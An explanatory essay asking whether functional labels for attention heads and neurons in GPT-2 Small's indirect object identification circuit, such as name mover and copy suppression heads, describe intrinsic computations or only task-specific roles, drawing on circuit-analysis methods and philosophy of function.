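# Do functional labels for attention heads and neurons describe what they compute or only what they do in one task?

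## Heads, neurons and the names a circuit analysis gives them

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of AI research that explains a neural network's behaviour by the computations inside it. Researchers often pick one thing that a language model does, find the parts of the network that produce it, and give those parts names such as "previous token head" or "name mover head". These names are functional labels, or short descriptions of what a part does. Researchers usually choose a label by studying one type of prompt, but the part runs on every text the model processes. The label may describe a computation that the part performs wherever it is active, or it may hold only for the task studied.

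The most familiar set of labels comes from *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), which analyzes how GPT-2 Small completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store ...". GPT-2 Small is the smallest of a family of models that OpenAI released in 2019. The evidence for these labels is hard to judge without knowing roughly how the model is built and what a circuit analysis measures, so this section explains both first.

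### The parts of a transformer

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At each position, it predicts the next token by calculating a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns these logits into probabilities by exponentiating them and scaling the results to add up to one. The difference between two logits therefore determines the ratio between the two probabilities, so a token whose logit is 3.56 higher than another's is about 35 times as likely.

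Nearly all current language models are transformers, and most circuit work describes them in the terms of Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. At each token position the model keeps a running vector, the residual stream. It starts as a vector that stands for the token itself. Every layer takes this vector as input and adds its own output back in. By the end, the stream is a plain sum:

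$$x_{\text{final}} = x_0 + \sum_{\text{heads}} h(x) + \sum_{\text{MLP layers}} m(x)$$

The logits are the product of $x_{\text{final}}$ and a matrix $W_U$, the unembedding. (The formulas here leave out a normalisation step that rescales the vector before each layer and before the logits, because it complicates the arithmetic.) Because the stream is a sum, a researcher can ask how much each term added to a token's score.

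The terms come from two types of layer. Attention layers consist of attention heads, which carry information from one position to another. The output of a head at position $i$ is

$$h(x)_i = \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, W_O W_V\, x_j, \qquad A = \text{softmax}(x^T W_Q^T W_K x).$$

$A_{ij}$ is how much position $i$ attends to position $j$. The head computes it by comparing a "query" vector at $i$ with a "key" vector at $j$, using the weights $W_Q^T W_K$, which form its QK circuit. The product $W_O W_V$ forms the OV circuit, which determines what the head adds to the residual stream at position $i$ when it attends to position $j$. Elhage and colleagues stress that these two operations are separable. A researcher can hold the attention pattern fixed and study what the head writes, or ignore what it writes and study where it attends. A label can therefore describe one circuit correctly without describing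 the other at all.

Heads in later layers take their input from a residual stream that earlier heads have changed. An earlier head can change where a later head attends by altering its queries or keys. It can also alter the values, which are the vectors that the later head moves.

The other type of layer, the MLP layer, consists of neurons. A neuron takes a weighted sum of the residual stream at its own position, applies a simple non-linear function to get an activation, and adds a fixed vector, scaled by that activation, to the stream. It cannot move information from other positions. The dispute covers labels for both attention heads and neurons, but the analysis of GPT-2 Small labels only heads because the task depends on moving information between words.

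### How researchers measure a component's contribution

Suppose the right answer is "Mary" and the tempting wrong one is "John". The logit difference is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John", and circuit analyses use it as their measure of success. Direct logit attribution divides this number among the components. One takes the vector a component adds to the final stream and multiplies it by the columns of $W_U$ for the two tokens. *On the Similarity of Circuits across Languages* (2024), a study of verb agreement in the model Gemma 2B, writes the result for a component $c$ as

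$$f^c(x)\,W_U[:,g] - f^c(x)\,W_U[:,b],$$

with $g$ the good token and $b$ the bad one. A head that adds, say, 2.0 to the logit of "Mary" and 0.5 to that of "John" contributes 1.5. The method counts direct effects only. A head that does all its work by redirecting the attention of a later head scores close to zero.

Ablation detects such indirect effects. The researcher replaces a component's output with zero, or with its average over a set of reference prompts, and runs the rest of the model as usual. The same component can look unimportant or essential on the same task, depending on what replaces its output. Wang and his co-authors first averaged over ordinary prompts of their task and found that ablating the heads that detect the repeated name did little harm. That average removed the information about which name was repeated but kept the information that one was. When they instead used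 reference prompts with three different names ("Mary and John went to the store, Anna gave a drink to"), they found that the heads mattered.

Path patching is more selective and tests a single route between two components. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, lay the procedure out as four runs of the model. In the form Wang's team used, it goes like this:

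1. Run the model on the original prompt and store the output of every head.
2. Do the same for a second prompt that differs in the detail of interest.
3. Run the original prompt again, giving one head (the sender) its output from the second prompt and freezing all other heads at their original outputs. Record what happens to the input of the chosen receiver, which may be the queries of a later head or the final residual stream.
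4. Run the original prompt a last time with only the receiver's input changed to the recorded value, and measure the logit difference.

If the difference falls, the route from sender to receiver carried something needed for the task. The analyst can start at the logits, find the heads that affect them directly, then find the heads that affect those heads, and so on back towards the input. The resulting set of components and connections is the circuit for the task.

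### The indirect object identification circuit

The task in the GPT-2 Small analysis is indirect object identification, or IOI. Two people appear in the first part of a sentence, one of them (the subject, S) appears again, and the model has to supply the other (the indirect object, IO). The researchers filled fifteen templates, each in two name orders, with everyday places and objects and names from a list of 100 English first names. GPT-2 Small handles these prompts well, with an average logit difference of 3.56 in favor of the correct name. It scores the repeated name higher in only 0.7% of cases.

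The circuit works roughly by elimination. Some heads detect that "John" occurs twice and where. Others move this information to the last position, "to", where it steers a final group of heads away from "John", so that they copy the remaining name. This shortcut can fail on prompts that also mention Mary twice. The abstract on the 2023 conference's site gives 28 heads, but the published class lists add up to 26, which is the usual figure. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (Haklay, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) tabulates eighteen of these in six classes, and *ObserverBench* (2026) lists the other eight, the backup heads. In the table, "9.6" means head 6 of layer 9, counting from zero.

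| Class | Heads | Position in the example | Attends mainly to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous token heads | 2.2, 4.11 | "went" | first "John" |
| Duplicate token heads | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | second "John" | first "John" |
| Induction heads | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | second "John" | "went" |
| S-inhibition heads | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | final "to" | second "John" |
| Name mover heads | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | final "to" | "Mary" |
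| Negative name mover heads | 10.7, 11.10 | final "to" | "Mary" |
| Backup name mover heads | 9.0 and 9.7; 10.1, 10.2, 10.6 and 10.10; 11.2 and 11.9 | final "to" | varies by head |

### Name movers and the copy score

The analysis began at the output, where path patching from each head to the logits identified three heads that raised the logit difference. On IOI prompts, these heads attend to "Mary", and the more they attend to a name, the more strongly they write in that name's direction. This is why they are called "name movers".

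The evidence so far comes from behaviour on the task. The researchers also tested the OV circuit separately from the attention pattern. They took the residual stream at the position of a name, just after the first MLP layer, and multiplied it by a head's OV matrix, as if the head attended only to that name. They then converted the result to logits and checked whether the same name was among the five highest-scoring tokens. A head's copy score is the proportion of times it was. All three name movers scored above 95%, while the average head scored under 20%.

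Two other heads, 10.7 and 11.10, attend much as the name movers do but lower the logits of the tokens they attend to. With the sign of the OV matrix reversed, their copy score was 98%, against 12% for an average head. The team called them negative name movers and guessed that they help keep the model from making confident mistakes. Later research treats what they do as an instance of a broader behaviour, copy suppression.

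The copy score is the best evidence in the analysis for a label that applies beyond the task, because no IOI sentence structure enters the calculation except what the residual stream has picked up by the first layer. But the calculation leaves out the QK circuit, so a head with a perfect score might hardly ever attend to names in other text. The researchers also tested only names, so a head that copied every token it attended to, including verbs and punctuation, would score just as well. The original appendices contain some evidence of this broader copying. On repeated sequences of random tokens, most of the name movers and backup heads also promote the correct next token, and the negative heads suppress it. The word "name" in "name mover" may therefore reflect the test material more than the head.

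"Copy" is no easier to define. Elhage and colleagues tentatively chose the eigenvalues of the full OV circuit as a statistic for identifying copying heads. When these are positive, groups of tokens tend to raise their own logits, and by that standard 10 of the 12 heads in a one-layer model copy. But a matrix can have only positive eigenvalues and still lower the logits of some of the tokens it receives. In somewhat larger models, they also saw heads that carry over gender, number or tense from nearby words without reproducing any particular word. Whether that counts as copying depends on the definition, and the copy score's top-five rule is one of several possible definitions.

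### S-inhibition heads

The researchers next asked why the name movers attend to "Mary" rather than "John". Using path patching to the name movers' queries, they identified four heads. When they patched all four at once, the name movers attended more to the first "John" and less to "Mary". They called the four S-inhibition heads because these heads reduce the name movers' attention to S, which is "John" in this example.

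Nothing in the label says what the heads write, and finding out took separate experiments. The team patched in outputs from altered prompts, some with different names in the same places and some with the places of the two names exchanged. Two signals came apart, one for the identity of the repeated name and one for its position. With $S_{\text{pos}}$ equal to 1 for the original position signal and −1 for a reversed one, and $S_{\text{tok}}$ likewise for the name (0 if the name is unrelated), the logit difference came close to

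$$2.31\,S_{\text{pos}} + 0.99\,S_{\text{tok}},$$

with an average error of 7% of the baseline. Position counts for more than twice as much as identity. A reader of the label "S-inhibition" would probably expect the reverse.

Later work supports the connection itself. *Every Component Is a Lookup* (2026) traced the inputs of the name movers over 100 prompts. S-inhibition heads were the strongest source for the name movers' queries every time but ranked only tenth for their keys, which agrees with the original account of the route. *Discovering Transformer Circuits via a Hybrid Attribution and Pruning Framework* (2025) reports that automated methods that score connections one by one give S-inhibition heads low scores. At strict thresholds, these methods leave the heads out of the recovered circuit even though the task depends on them. This is roughly what one would expect of heads that contribute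 by changing what other heads do. For the same reason, the label has no obvious application to a text on which the name movers do nothing.

### Heads with a check on random tokens

The researchers used path patching to the values of the S-inhibition heads to find heads that act at the second "John", then sorted these by attention pattern. They named the ones that attend to the first "John" duplicate token heads. Others attend to the word after it, "went", which is the known attention pattern of induction heads. Elhage and colleagues had introduced that term for heads that continue a repeated pattern. After A B … A, an induction head attends to B and raises its logit. Induction heads depend on an earlier head that marks B as the successor of A, so the researchers searched for heads that influence the induction heads' keys and found two that attend to the preceding token.

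The researchers then tested these three classes outside the task. They ran GPT-2 Small on sequences of 100 random tokens repeated once, which have no grammar, names or indirect objects. For each head, they computed three average attention scores. The previous token score is the average attention from a token to the one just before it. The duplicate score is the average attention from a token in the second half to its earlier occurrence, 100 places back. The induction score is the average attention from a token in the second half to the token that followed its earlier occurrence, 99 places back.

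Heads 2.2 and 4.11 had the highest previous token scores in the model. Heads 0.1 and 3.0 were among the top three for duplicate token scores. Heads 5.5 and 6.9 were among the top five for induction scores, and they raised the logit of the token that came next, as the definition of an induction head also requires.

The remaining heads matched their labels less well. The random-token test did not detect head 0.10, labelled a "fuzzy" duplicate token head. On web text it attends mostly to the current token, and also to an earlier occurrence when the current token is a repeated name. Heads 5.8 and 5.9 are "fuzzy" induction heads. Head 5.8 gives "went" more attention than any other word, but less than 0.1 of the total. All three were included in the circuit through a secondary route, their effect on the keys of the S-inhibition heads. Summary lists of the circuit omit "fuzzy" and so present four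 induction heads and three duplicate token heads without distinguishing them.

A random-token test is fairly demanding, but it covers only one kind of text. Haklay and colleagues describe a case in another model, Pythia-160M. Earlier researchers had labelled head 2.6 a previous token head in the IOI circuit, but on 150 passages from a large text collection, the head attended most to the preceding token in only 42% of cases.

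### Names of different kinds

The label for the last class, the backup name movers, came from an ablation experiment and could not have come from observing the intact model. When the team ablated the three name movers, performance barely fell because other heads took over their function. The team gave the label "backup" to the eight most influential of these heads that had no other label.

The seven labels in the diagram are based on different kinds of facts. "Previous token" and "duplicate token" describe where a head attends, which anyone can test on any text by looking at the attention pattern. "Induction" adds a condition on the head's output. "Name mover" mostly describes what a head writes. "S-inhibition" describes a head's effect on other heads, using a term (S for subject) that is defined only within the task. "Backup" describes what would happen if other heads were missing.

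The label "negative name mover" is ambiguous. Merullo and colleagues repeated the IOI analysis on GPT-2 Medium and found the same circuit with small changes, including a single negative head, 19.1. The negative heads in GPT-2 Small attend to Mary, the right answer, and lower its logit. Head 19.1 instead attends to the second John and lowers the logit of the wrong answer, and it was the most important head for the logit difference. The label fits both models if "negative" refers to the sign of what a head writes, but it fits only GPT-2 Small if "negative" refers to the effect on the answer.

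### What the original validation covered

Wang's team also tested the circuit as a whole. To measure faithfulness, they ablated everything outside the circuit, and the model kept 87% of its logit difference. For minimality, they showed that removing any head in the circuit changes the logit difference by at least 1% of its original value once a suitable set of other heads is gone. Completeness requires the circuit and the full model to respond alike when both lose the same heads. This held for random sets and for whole classes of heads, but a search for counterexamples found sets whose removal left the two logit differences up to 3.09 apart, or 87% of the original logit difference.

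These tests check which heads belong in the circuit. If the names "induction" and "S-inhibition" were swapped in the diagram and the heads left in place, every score would stay the same. A smaller circuit, without the backup heads, the negative heads and the borderline members, came closer to the full model's logit difference (0.1 away, compared with 0.46 for the larger circuit), so faithfulness does not even determine which heads need a label.

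"Interpretability in the Wild: a Circuit for Indirect Object Identification in GPT-2 small" lists checks on its labels that the authors omitted for lack of time. They had not tested whether the QK matrix of the duplicate token heads responds to identical tokens, or whether the OV matrix copies information about position. Nor had they analyzed the weights to confirm the induction mechanism. They noted that induction heads have a previously undescribed role in this circuit, where their output works as a position signal and not as a prediction of the next token. They also did not understand why the S-inhibition heads attend where they do, or what the MLP layers contribute.

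Later researchers have filled in some of this and also use the labels as reference data. Haklay and colleagues had an AI agent, built on the model Claude Opus 4.1, investigate the heads of published circuits one at a time, and a second model judged whether its descriptions matched the human ones. They also devised a check that needs no descriptions. If two heads do the same job, exchanging their QK or OV weights should hardly change the model's output. By this measure, head 10.0 is closer to the other name movers than to the other classes, and the human grouping of the IOI heads scores 0.21 on a scale from −1 to 1, where random groupings average −0.28. This is reasonable support for the grouping, but it comes from 40 prompts of the original task and doesn't test the wording of the labels. Agreement between the agent's descriptions and the human ones is weaker evidence than it seems, because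 Claude could recite the circuit's heads and their roles from memory when asked directly, without any experiments, though it wrongly added two heads to the duplicate token class.

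## Three things a functional label can claim

The sentence "head 9.9 of GPT-2 Small is a name mover head" has at least three readings. It can mean that the head's weights make it copy any name it attends to, whatever the text. It can mean that the head mostly copies names when the model processes ordinary writing. Or it can mean only that the head raises the score of the right name on IOI prompts. Any one of these can be true while the other two are false, so they need separate definitions.

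Let $f_c(x)$ be the output of a component $c$ (a head or a neuron) when its input from the residual stream is $x$. For a head, $x$ includes the vectors at all earlier positions. A label proposes some simpler function $g$, such as "copy the attended name". The broadest claim is that

$$f_c(x) \approx g(x) \quad \text{for every input } x,$$

and a label that makes this claim is an intrinsic label. The claim about typical behaviour asks only that $g$ fit most inputs drawn from some large body of text $D$:

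$$\Pr_{x \sim D}\big[f_c(x) \approx g(x)\big] \ge 1 - \varepsilon.$$

The narrowest claim concerns an effect. A researcher picks a set of prompts $T$, a score $s$ and a replacement value $r$, and measures how far the score falls on average when $r$ takes the place of the component's output:

$$\Delta_c(T, s, r) = \mathbb{E}_{p \sim T}\big[\, s(p) - s(p \,;\, f_c \leftarrow r)\,\big].$$

A task-relative label means that $\Delta_c$ is far from zero for a stated $T$, $s$ and $r$. Because the formula doesn't include $g$, it can establish that a head matters to a task, but the evidence for calling the head a "name mover" has to come from elsewhere, usually its attention patterns and weights. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) defines the field partly by the requirement that its explanations run step by step from cause to effect without gaps. A drop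 in score doesn't meet this requirement, because it leaves a gap at the component being studied.

### A fixed computation can lack a short description

Once training ends, the weights stop changing, so $f_c$ is a single mathematical function that always gives the same output for the same input. In this sense every head has a fixed computation, and no experiment could show otherwise. A head that appears to change roles between tasks is applying the same function to a different $x$.

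A complete description of what a head computes may be too long to be useful. An attention head in GPT-2 Small has about 197,000 weights, in four matrices of 768 by 64. Listing them describes the head exactly but doesn't explain what it does. The general formula for attention is short and exact, but it applies to every head in the model, so it doesn't distinguish one from another. A useful label has to be shorter than the list of weights and more specific than the formula, and such a label may not exist for every head. Training lowers the model's prediction error, and a head that does five unrelated things can lower it as much as a head that does one. The shortest accurate description of a head that does several unrelated things may be a list of cases that grows with every new kind of text someone examines.

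Neurons have a simpler version of the same problem. A neuron's exact rule fits on one line, but it includes a weighted sum over hundreds of coordinates of the residual stream, and the passages that make that sum large may have nothing in common that a reader could name. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) observe that neurons, individual weights and attention heads often don't correspond to any meaningful role, and that many researchers have therefore moved to more abstract or distributed units.

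A claim about typical behaviour avoids some of this by allowing exceptions, but the exceptions may be the cases that matter. Suppose a description fits a head at 95% of positions in a large sample of web text. Sentences built like IOI prompts make up far less than 5% of web text, so the description could be wrong about all of them and still reach 95%. The percentage also depends on the choice of $D$, and would differ between a sample of computer code and a sample of novels. A head may also write almost nothing at most positions, and a count that weights all positions equally would then mostly reflect those positions.

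### One head, three task labels

The contribution $\Delta_c$ depends on all three of its arguments. Suppose a head adds 3 times its attention weight on a token to that token's logit. We ignore any effect on later components and set the replacement value to zero. On one task, the head's attention weight is 0.7 on the right answer and 0.1 on the wrong one, so it contributes 2.1 − 0.3 = +1.8 to the logit difference. On another task, the weights are 0.2 and 0.6, and the contribution is 0.6 − 1.8 = −1.2. If the head attends to both tokens equally, it contributes nothing to the difference.

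| Attention to right answer | Attention to wrong answer | Contribution to logit difference | Contribution to right answer's logit alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.1 | +1.8 | +2.1 |
| 0.2 | 0.6 | −1.2 | +0.6 |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 | +1.2 |

A researcher who studied only the first task would probably call this an answer-moving head. One who studied only the second would give it a name with "negative" in it, and one who studied only the third would leave it out of the circuit. All three measurements are correct, and the head did the same thing each time. The intrinsic label "copies what it attends to" fits every row of the table, but predicting the numbers also requires knowing where the head attends. The QK circuit may follow a far more complicated rule than the OV circuit, in which case only what the head writes has a short description.

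The last column shows the effect of changing the score. If the score is the right answer's logit alone, the head helps on all three tasks, including the one where it lowers the logit difference. If the score is the right answer's probability, the head's effect also depends on the starting odds. Adding 1.8 to the logit difference multiplies the odds of the right answer by about six. With only two candidates and even odds, the probability rises from 0.50 to 0.86. If the odds were already a thousand to one, it rises by less than 0.001, so the head looks irrelevant.

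The measured contribution depends just as much on the replacement value. Suppose the researcher replaces the head's output with its average over reference prompts that have the same two candidate tokens, where its attention weights average 0.5 and 0.3. The replacement then contributes 0.6, so the measured contribution on the first task falls from 1.8 to 1.2. If the head's attention is the same on the reference prompts as on the test prompts, the measured contribution falls to zero. Something similar happened in the IOI study, where averaging over ordinary task prompts hid the importance of the heads that detect the repeated name.

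*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) lists two further difficulties with these measurements. The replacement can push the model into internal states that never occur on real text, so the score drop partly reflects how the model handles those states. Later components can also compensate for the loss, which the paper calls the "Hydra effect" and others call self-repair. If later heads restore 1.5 of the 1.8 logits, ablation measures a contribution of 0.3, while direct logit attribution measures 1.8.

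The formula is close to standard practice. Mohapatra and Bassett (2026), in *Task Context Shapes Component Roles in Language Models*, define a component's "importance" as the fall in the logit margin of the correct answer when the component's average over reference prompts replaces its output. They also define a second quantity, "influence", which takes the response of a later component as its score. They push a head's output a fixed distance $\delta$ in one direction and then in the opposite one, and record the response $z_j$ at a later site $j$:

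$$I_{ij} = \frac{z_j^{+} - z_j^{-}}{2\delta}.$$

In all four models where importance and influence were compared, changing the task altered the pattern of influence more than the pattern of importance. A label based on importance alone could therefore look stable across two tasks even though the head's effect on later heads had changed.

### Causal roles and selected effects

Philosophers of biology have long disagreed about what "function" means, and one of the main accounts fits circuit analysis well. In *Functional Analysis*, Cummins (1975) argues that a part has the function of doing F if it can do F and that ability is part of a good explanation of something the larger system can do. The heart functions as a pump because its pumping helps explain how the circulatory system transports food and oxygen. The heart also makes noise, and Cummins thinks calling it a noise-maker sounds wrong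 only because no familiar explanation uses the noise. If heart sounds helped explain something psychological, making noise would be a function of the heart relative to that explanation.

His factory example is even closer to the case of a shared attention head. An assembly line may make several products, and a worker's ability may be irrelevant to one product but be his function in making another. On this account, a question about the worker's function is incomplete unless it specifies a product.

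In the IOI study, the capacity to be explained is completing a certain kind of sentence, the circuit diagram is the explanation, and the labels name the abilities. On Cummins's account, a large $\Delta_c$ is not enough, because the part must also have the ability that its label names. An ability is a disposition, so there must be conditions under which the part would reliably show it. Anyone who applies a task-relative label with real descriptive content therefore also makes a small general claim. Calling a head a "name mover on IOI prompts" implies that it can move names, and its behavior on other prompts could be evidence against that.

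Cummins also explains why a label isn't refuted when ablating the part has little effect. Earlier accounts tied a part's function to whether the part is necessary. He objects that a left kidney filters blood even though the right one could do the job alone. Likewise, the existence of backup heads doesn't change what the name mover heads do when present.

He adds that functional explanations explain more when the abilities of the parts are much simpler than the capacity of the whole and different in kind from it. The label "attends to the previous token" meets this standard well. The label "indirect object finder" would meet it poorly, because it attributes the whole task to one head without explaining how the task is done.

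The rival account goes back to Larry Wright's article "Functions" (1973), which, according to Godfrey-Smith (1993), in *Functions*, changed the direction of the debate. On this account, a thing's function is the effect that explains why the thing is there. Hearts both pump and make noise, but only pumping is their function, because hearts exist because they pumped. In the standard evolutionary version, which Buller sets out, a trait has the function of producing an effect if it was once selected over alternatives because it had produced that effect. This explains how a trait can malfunction. A diseased heart that cannot pump still has the function of pumping, whereas Cummins's definition requires that it be able to pump.

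It isn't obvious what "selected" could mean for a head. In its simplest form, training repeats one step many times. It takes a batch of text $B_t$, computes the prediction error $L$, and moves the weights $\theta$ a little in the direction that lowers it. The final weights are therefore

$$\theta_{\text{final}} = \theta_0 - \eta \sum_t \nabla L(\theta_t; B_t),$$

where $\eta$ is the step size. Nothing here resembles a population of rival heads from which the fittest survive, so the condition "over alternatives" is hard to meet. One could reply that the gradient does compare the current weights with slightly different ones and moves towards the better. That is a thin sort of competition, but it does make the weights depend on the effects that earlier versions of them had.

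*The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) is a philosophical paper on a closely related question, whether a language model's internal states can be about anything in the world. According to the paper, it is widely accepted that training is a learning-like process and less clear that it includes the right kind of selection, though on some prominent theories learning is enough. Barack (2024), in *Context and Neural Function*, also counts learning, along with evolution, development and control, among the things that can give a part of the brain a function it may fail to perform.

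If learning is enough to give a head a selected function, that function is whatever effect on predicting the training text shaped the head's weights. The sum above makes this partly an empirical question, because one could in principle find out which batches pushed the head towards its present form. IOI-like sentences are presumably a tiny share of the training text, so the selected function would probably not be specific to that task or easy to describe briefly.

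A striking property of a component may also have no selected function. *Position* (2026), which argues that a science of AI has to study training itself, criticizes most interpretability research for describing a model's computations without asking why they developed. Its example is neurons in image classifiers that respond to a single class of object, which looked like promising units for interpretation but turned out to be a side effect of training. Biologists call such by-products spandrels, and the philosopher Millikan treats the biologically useful ones as a kind of Cummins function, because a by-product can still play a causal role. The IOI study did not examine how the heads got their weights, so its labels can only be claims about causal roles.

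### The dispute about brain regions

Neuroscientists have disagreed for two decades about a similar choice in labeling brain regions. Klein's *Cognitive Ontology and Region- versus Network-oriented Analyses* (2012) describes a typical case. A patch of the left fusiform gyrus is more active when people look at words than when they look at checkerboards, so researchers named it the visual word form area. It is also active when people name pictures or patches of color, or read braille.

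The neuroscientists Cathy Price and Karl Friston responded in 2005 that the label was too specific. They argued that a region's fixed wiring limits what it can do, so one description should cover every task that activates it. For the fusiform patch they suggested "sensorimotor integration". Klein makes the best case for their idea with an analogy from software. A subroutine for Fourier transforms picks out fine detail in an image program and separates channels in an audio program, but it always turns a signal into its frequencies.

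He then uses a second analogy to argue against them. The pistons of a diesel truck usually drive it forward, but when an engine brake is engaged they compress air and slow it down. The only description that covers both jobs is something like "affects the truck's speed", which is true of everything under the hood. "Sensorimotor integration" has the same weakness, since most of the cortex does it. The head in the table above is like the Fourier routine, because one phrase describes what it does everywhere and still distinguishes it from other heads. Whether real heads are more like the routine or the pistons is an empirical question, and the answer may differ from head to head.

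People may also be tempted to reason backwards from a label. Poldrack, in *Can cognitive processes be inferred from neuroimaging data?* (2006), calls this reverse inference. Other studies found region Z active during process X, so someone who sees Z active concludes that X is going on. The argument is invalid unless Z is active only during X, but it can still provide some evidence. Poldrack estimated the strength of that evidence for Broca's area and language, using a database of 3,222 experimental comparisons. The area was active in 166 of the 869 that involved language (19%) and in 199 of the 2,353 that did not (8.5%). Activity there therefore raises the probability of language processing from 0.50 to 0.69, which is weak evidence by the usual convention. Activity in smaller regions was stronger evidence, raising the odds 4.5-fold for a cube 4 millimetres wide but only 1.7-fold for one 40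 millimetres wide.

Someone who infers that a model is moving names in a new task because its name mover heads are active there is making the same kind of argument. To support it, they would need to know how often those heads are active across broad text when no name is being moved, which a study of one task cannot show. The same problem affects "functional localization", a method that interpretability researchers have borrowed from neuroscience. *On Emergent Social World Models* (2026) describes it as finding the parts of a brain or a language model that respond more to stories requiring an ability, such as understanding someone's false belief, than to matched stories that do not. This comparison does not show what else activates those parts.

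Klein advises keeping specific labels and attaching a context to each. If a region does F in context C, and a new case falls within C, then the region does F there too. This inference is valid, but it depends on how C is defined. An IOI prompt is also a sentence with a repeated name and, more broadly, a text with repetition, and a label that holds for IOI prompts may fail in the broader contexts. Klein thinks the context should strictly be the network of active regions, and that the task is only a rough proxy for it.

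Burnston (2016), in *Computational neuroscience and localized neural function*, argues against the assumption that each part of the brain must have a single function. His main example is area MT, which textbooks describe as a motion detector. More than 93% of its cells also represent depth, many of them even when nothing moves. Burnston therefore recommends keeping an open-ended list of an area's functions, along with the contexts in which it performs each one. In a new context, researchers should first hypothesize that the area performs a function already on the list, then test that hypothesis. The area may do nothing there, or it may do something new, which is then added to the list. He doubts that more abstract computational descriptions would help, because the most general ones apply to nearly every brain area.

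Barack defends a middle position using the distinction between competence and performance from linguistics. MT is always competent to signal both motion and depth, and the context determines which it performs. Burnston had anticipated this reply. He grants that MT could be described as a fixed set of dispositions, but argues that a particular act of perception is explained by the disposition at work in it. Barack answers that explanations in neuroscience generalise over many episodes, including some in which the part fails, so they must refer to the stable competence.

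The argument is simpler for language models. Barack accepts that some changes in the network around a brain region can change what the region is competent to do. This can't happen to a head in a trained transformer, because the weights are fixed and the rest of the model can affect the head only through its input. The head therefore always has a stable competence, $f_c$ itself. That leaves Burnston's practical worry about whether anyone can state that competence without a long list of contexts.

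Williams and colleagues doubt that there is one correct way to divide a network into parts, and think a division should be judged by how well it serves explanation, prediction and intervention for a given purpose. The same test applies to labels. A contribution measured on IOI sentences may be enough to explain why GPT-2 Small gets those sentences right. Someone who plans to delete a head to suppress an unwanted behaviour needs to know much more, because the deletion affects every text the model processes.

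## Copy suppression and induction as general labels

Researchers have tried to describe two kinds of attention head in a way that holds on any text. The first is head 10.7 of GPT-2 Small, which researchers first labeled a "negative name mover" in the IOI circuit and later a "copy suppression" head. The second is the induction head, which appears in transformers of many sizes. "Copy suppression" and "induction" are probably the best candidates for intrinsic labels, but both leave out a good deal of what the heads do.

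### The mechanism of head 10.7

McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2024), in *Copy Suppression*, studied head 10.7 on OpenWebText, a public imitation of the web pages on which OpenAI trained GPT-2. They describe three steps, with "All's fair in love and" as the example:

1. Earlier parts of the model predict a token that already appears in the text, in this case "love".
2. Head 10.7 attends from the current position back to the earlier "love".
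3. The head writes a vector that lowers the logit of "love", which helps "war".

This description accounts for what the head does on IOI prompts without mentioning names or indirect objects. The name movers in layer 9 have already written "Mary" into the residual stream, so head 10.7 attends to "Mary" and lowers its logit, though not enough to change the model's answer. This does harm because "Mary" is the right answer. The head does the same thing in the proverb, but it helps there because the prediction it suppresses is wrong.

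For behavioural evidence, McDougall and colleagues sampled from the 5% of positions where ablating the head raised the prediction error most, because these account for half of the head's total benefit to the model. They counted a case as copy suppression if a token from the text was among the model's ten strongest predictions just before the head acted, among the two tokens the head attended to most, and among the ten whose logits the head lowered most. They read the model's predictions before the head with the logit lens, which multiplies the residual stream at an intermediate layer by the unembedding, as if the model stopped there. Of the sampled cases, 80% met all three conditions.

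Removing the head's direct contribution to the logits raised the average error by 0.0102, while removing its effects through later components raised it by 0.0016. A description of what the head does directly to the logits therefore covers most of how it reduces the model's error.

### The evidence in the weights

The copy score in the IOI study tested name movers on names only. For head 10.7, McDougall and colleagues ran a similar calculation on the whole vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens. Let $e_b$ be the vector that the first MLP layer produces from token $b$ alone, and let $u_a$ be the column of the unembedding for token $a$. Then

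$$u_a^T\, W_O W_V\, e_b$$

is the change in the logit of $a$ when the head attends only to $b$. For 84.70% of tokens, the token's own logit is among the ten that fall most when the head attends to it. For 98.86%, it is in the lowest 5%. Many of the exceptions are function words such as "of", "the" and "their".

The calculation uses an artificial input, so the researchers compared it with real text. They collected the cases in OpenWebText where the head gave a token more than 10% of its attention. In 78.24% of these cases, that token was among the ten that the head suppressed most, which is close to the rate predicted from the weights alone.

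For the QK circuit, the corresponding expression

$$u_a^T\, W_Q^T W_K\, e_b$$

scores how strongly the head attends to $b$ when the residual stream contains a prediction of $a$ and nothing else. For 95.72% of predicted tokens, the token with the highest score is the predicted token itself.

The head does respond to predictions. GPT-2 uses the same matrix to turn tokens into vectors and vectors into logits, so a head that only attended to earlier copies of the current token could also have explained this result. McDougall and colleagues tested this by building the query from the current token instead of a predicted one, and the median rank of the matching token dropped from first to below sixtieth.

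Duplicate token head 3.0 gave the opposite result. The matching token had a median rank of 2 when the query came from the current token and about 1,900 when it came from a prediction. This test is close to the check on duplicate token heads that *Interpretability in the Wild* listed as missing. For the name movers, the best median rank under any combination was 561, so the label "name mover" does not correspond to a comparably simple rule for where the head attends.

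### How much of the head the label explains

A mechanism can be real and still be a small part of what a head does. To find out how large a part it is, McDougall and colleagues removed everything else from the head and measured how much of its effect survived. A head's output is a weighted sum of one vector per attended token, and the researchers cut this sum down in two ways:

1. They ranked the tokens in the text by how strongly the model was predicting each one at that position, according to the logit lens. They kept the vectors from the top 5% and replaced the rest with averages.
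2. From each vector they kept, they took only the part along the unembedding direction of the token it came from, and only if that part lowered the token's logit.

They then compared the model's predictions before and after. If $\pi$ is the normal set of probabilities for the next token and $\pi'$ is the set after an ablation, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between them is

$$D(\pi \,\|\, \pi') = \sum_i \pi_i \log\frac{\pi_i}{\pi'_i},$$

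which is zero when the two are identical. They averaged this over OpenWebText twice, once for the reduced head ($D_{\text{reduced}}$) and once with the head's whole direct contribution replaced by its mean ($D_{\text{mean}}$). The share of the head's effect that copy suppression explains is

$$1 - \frac{D_{\text{reduced}}}{D_{\text{mean}}} = 76.9\%.$$

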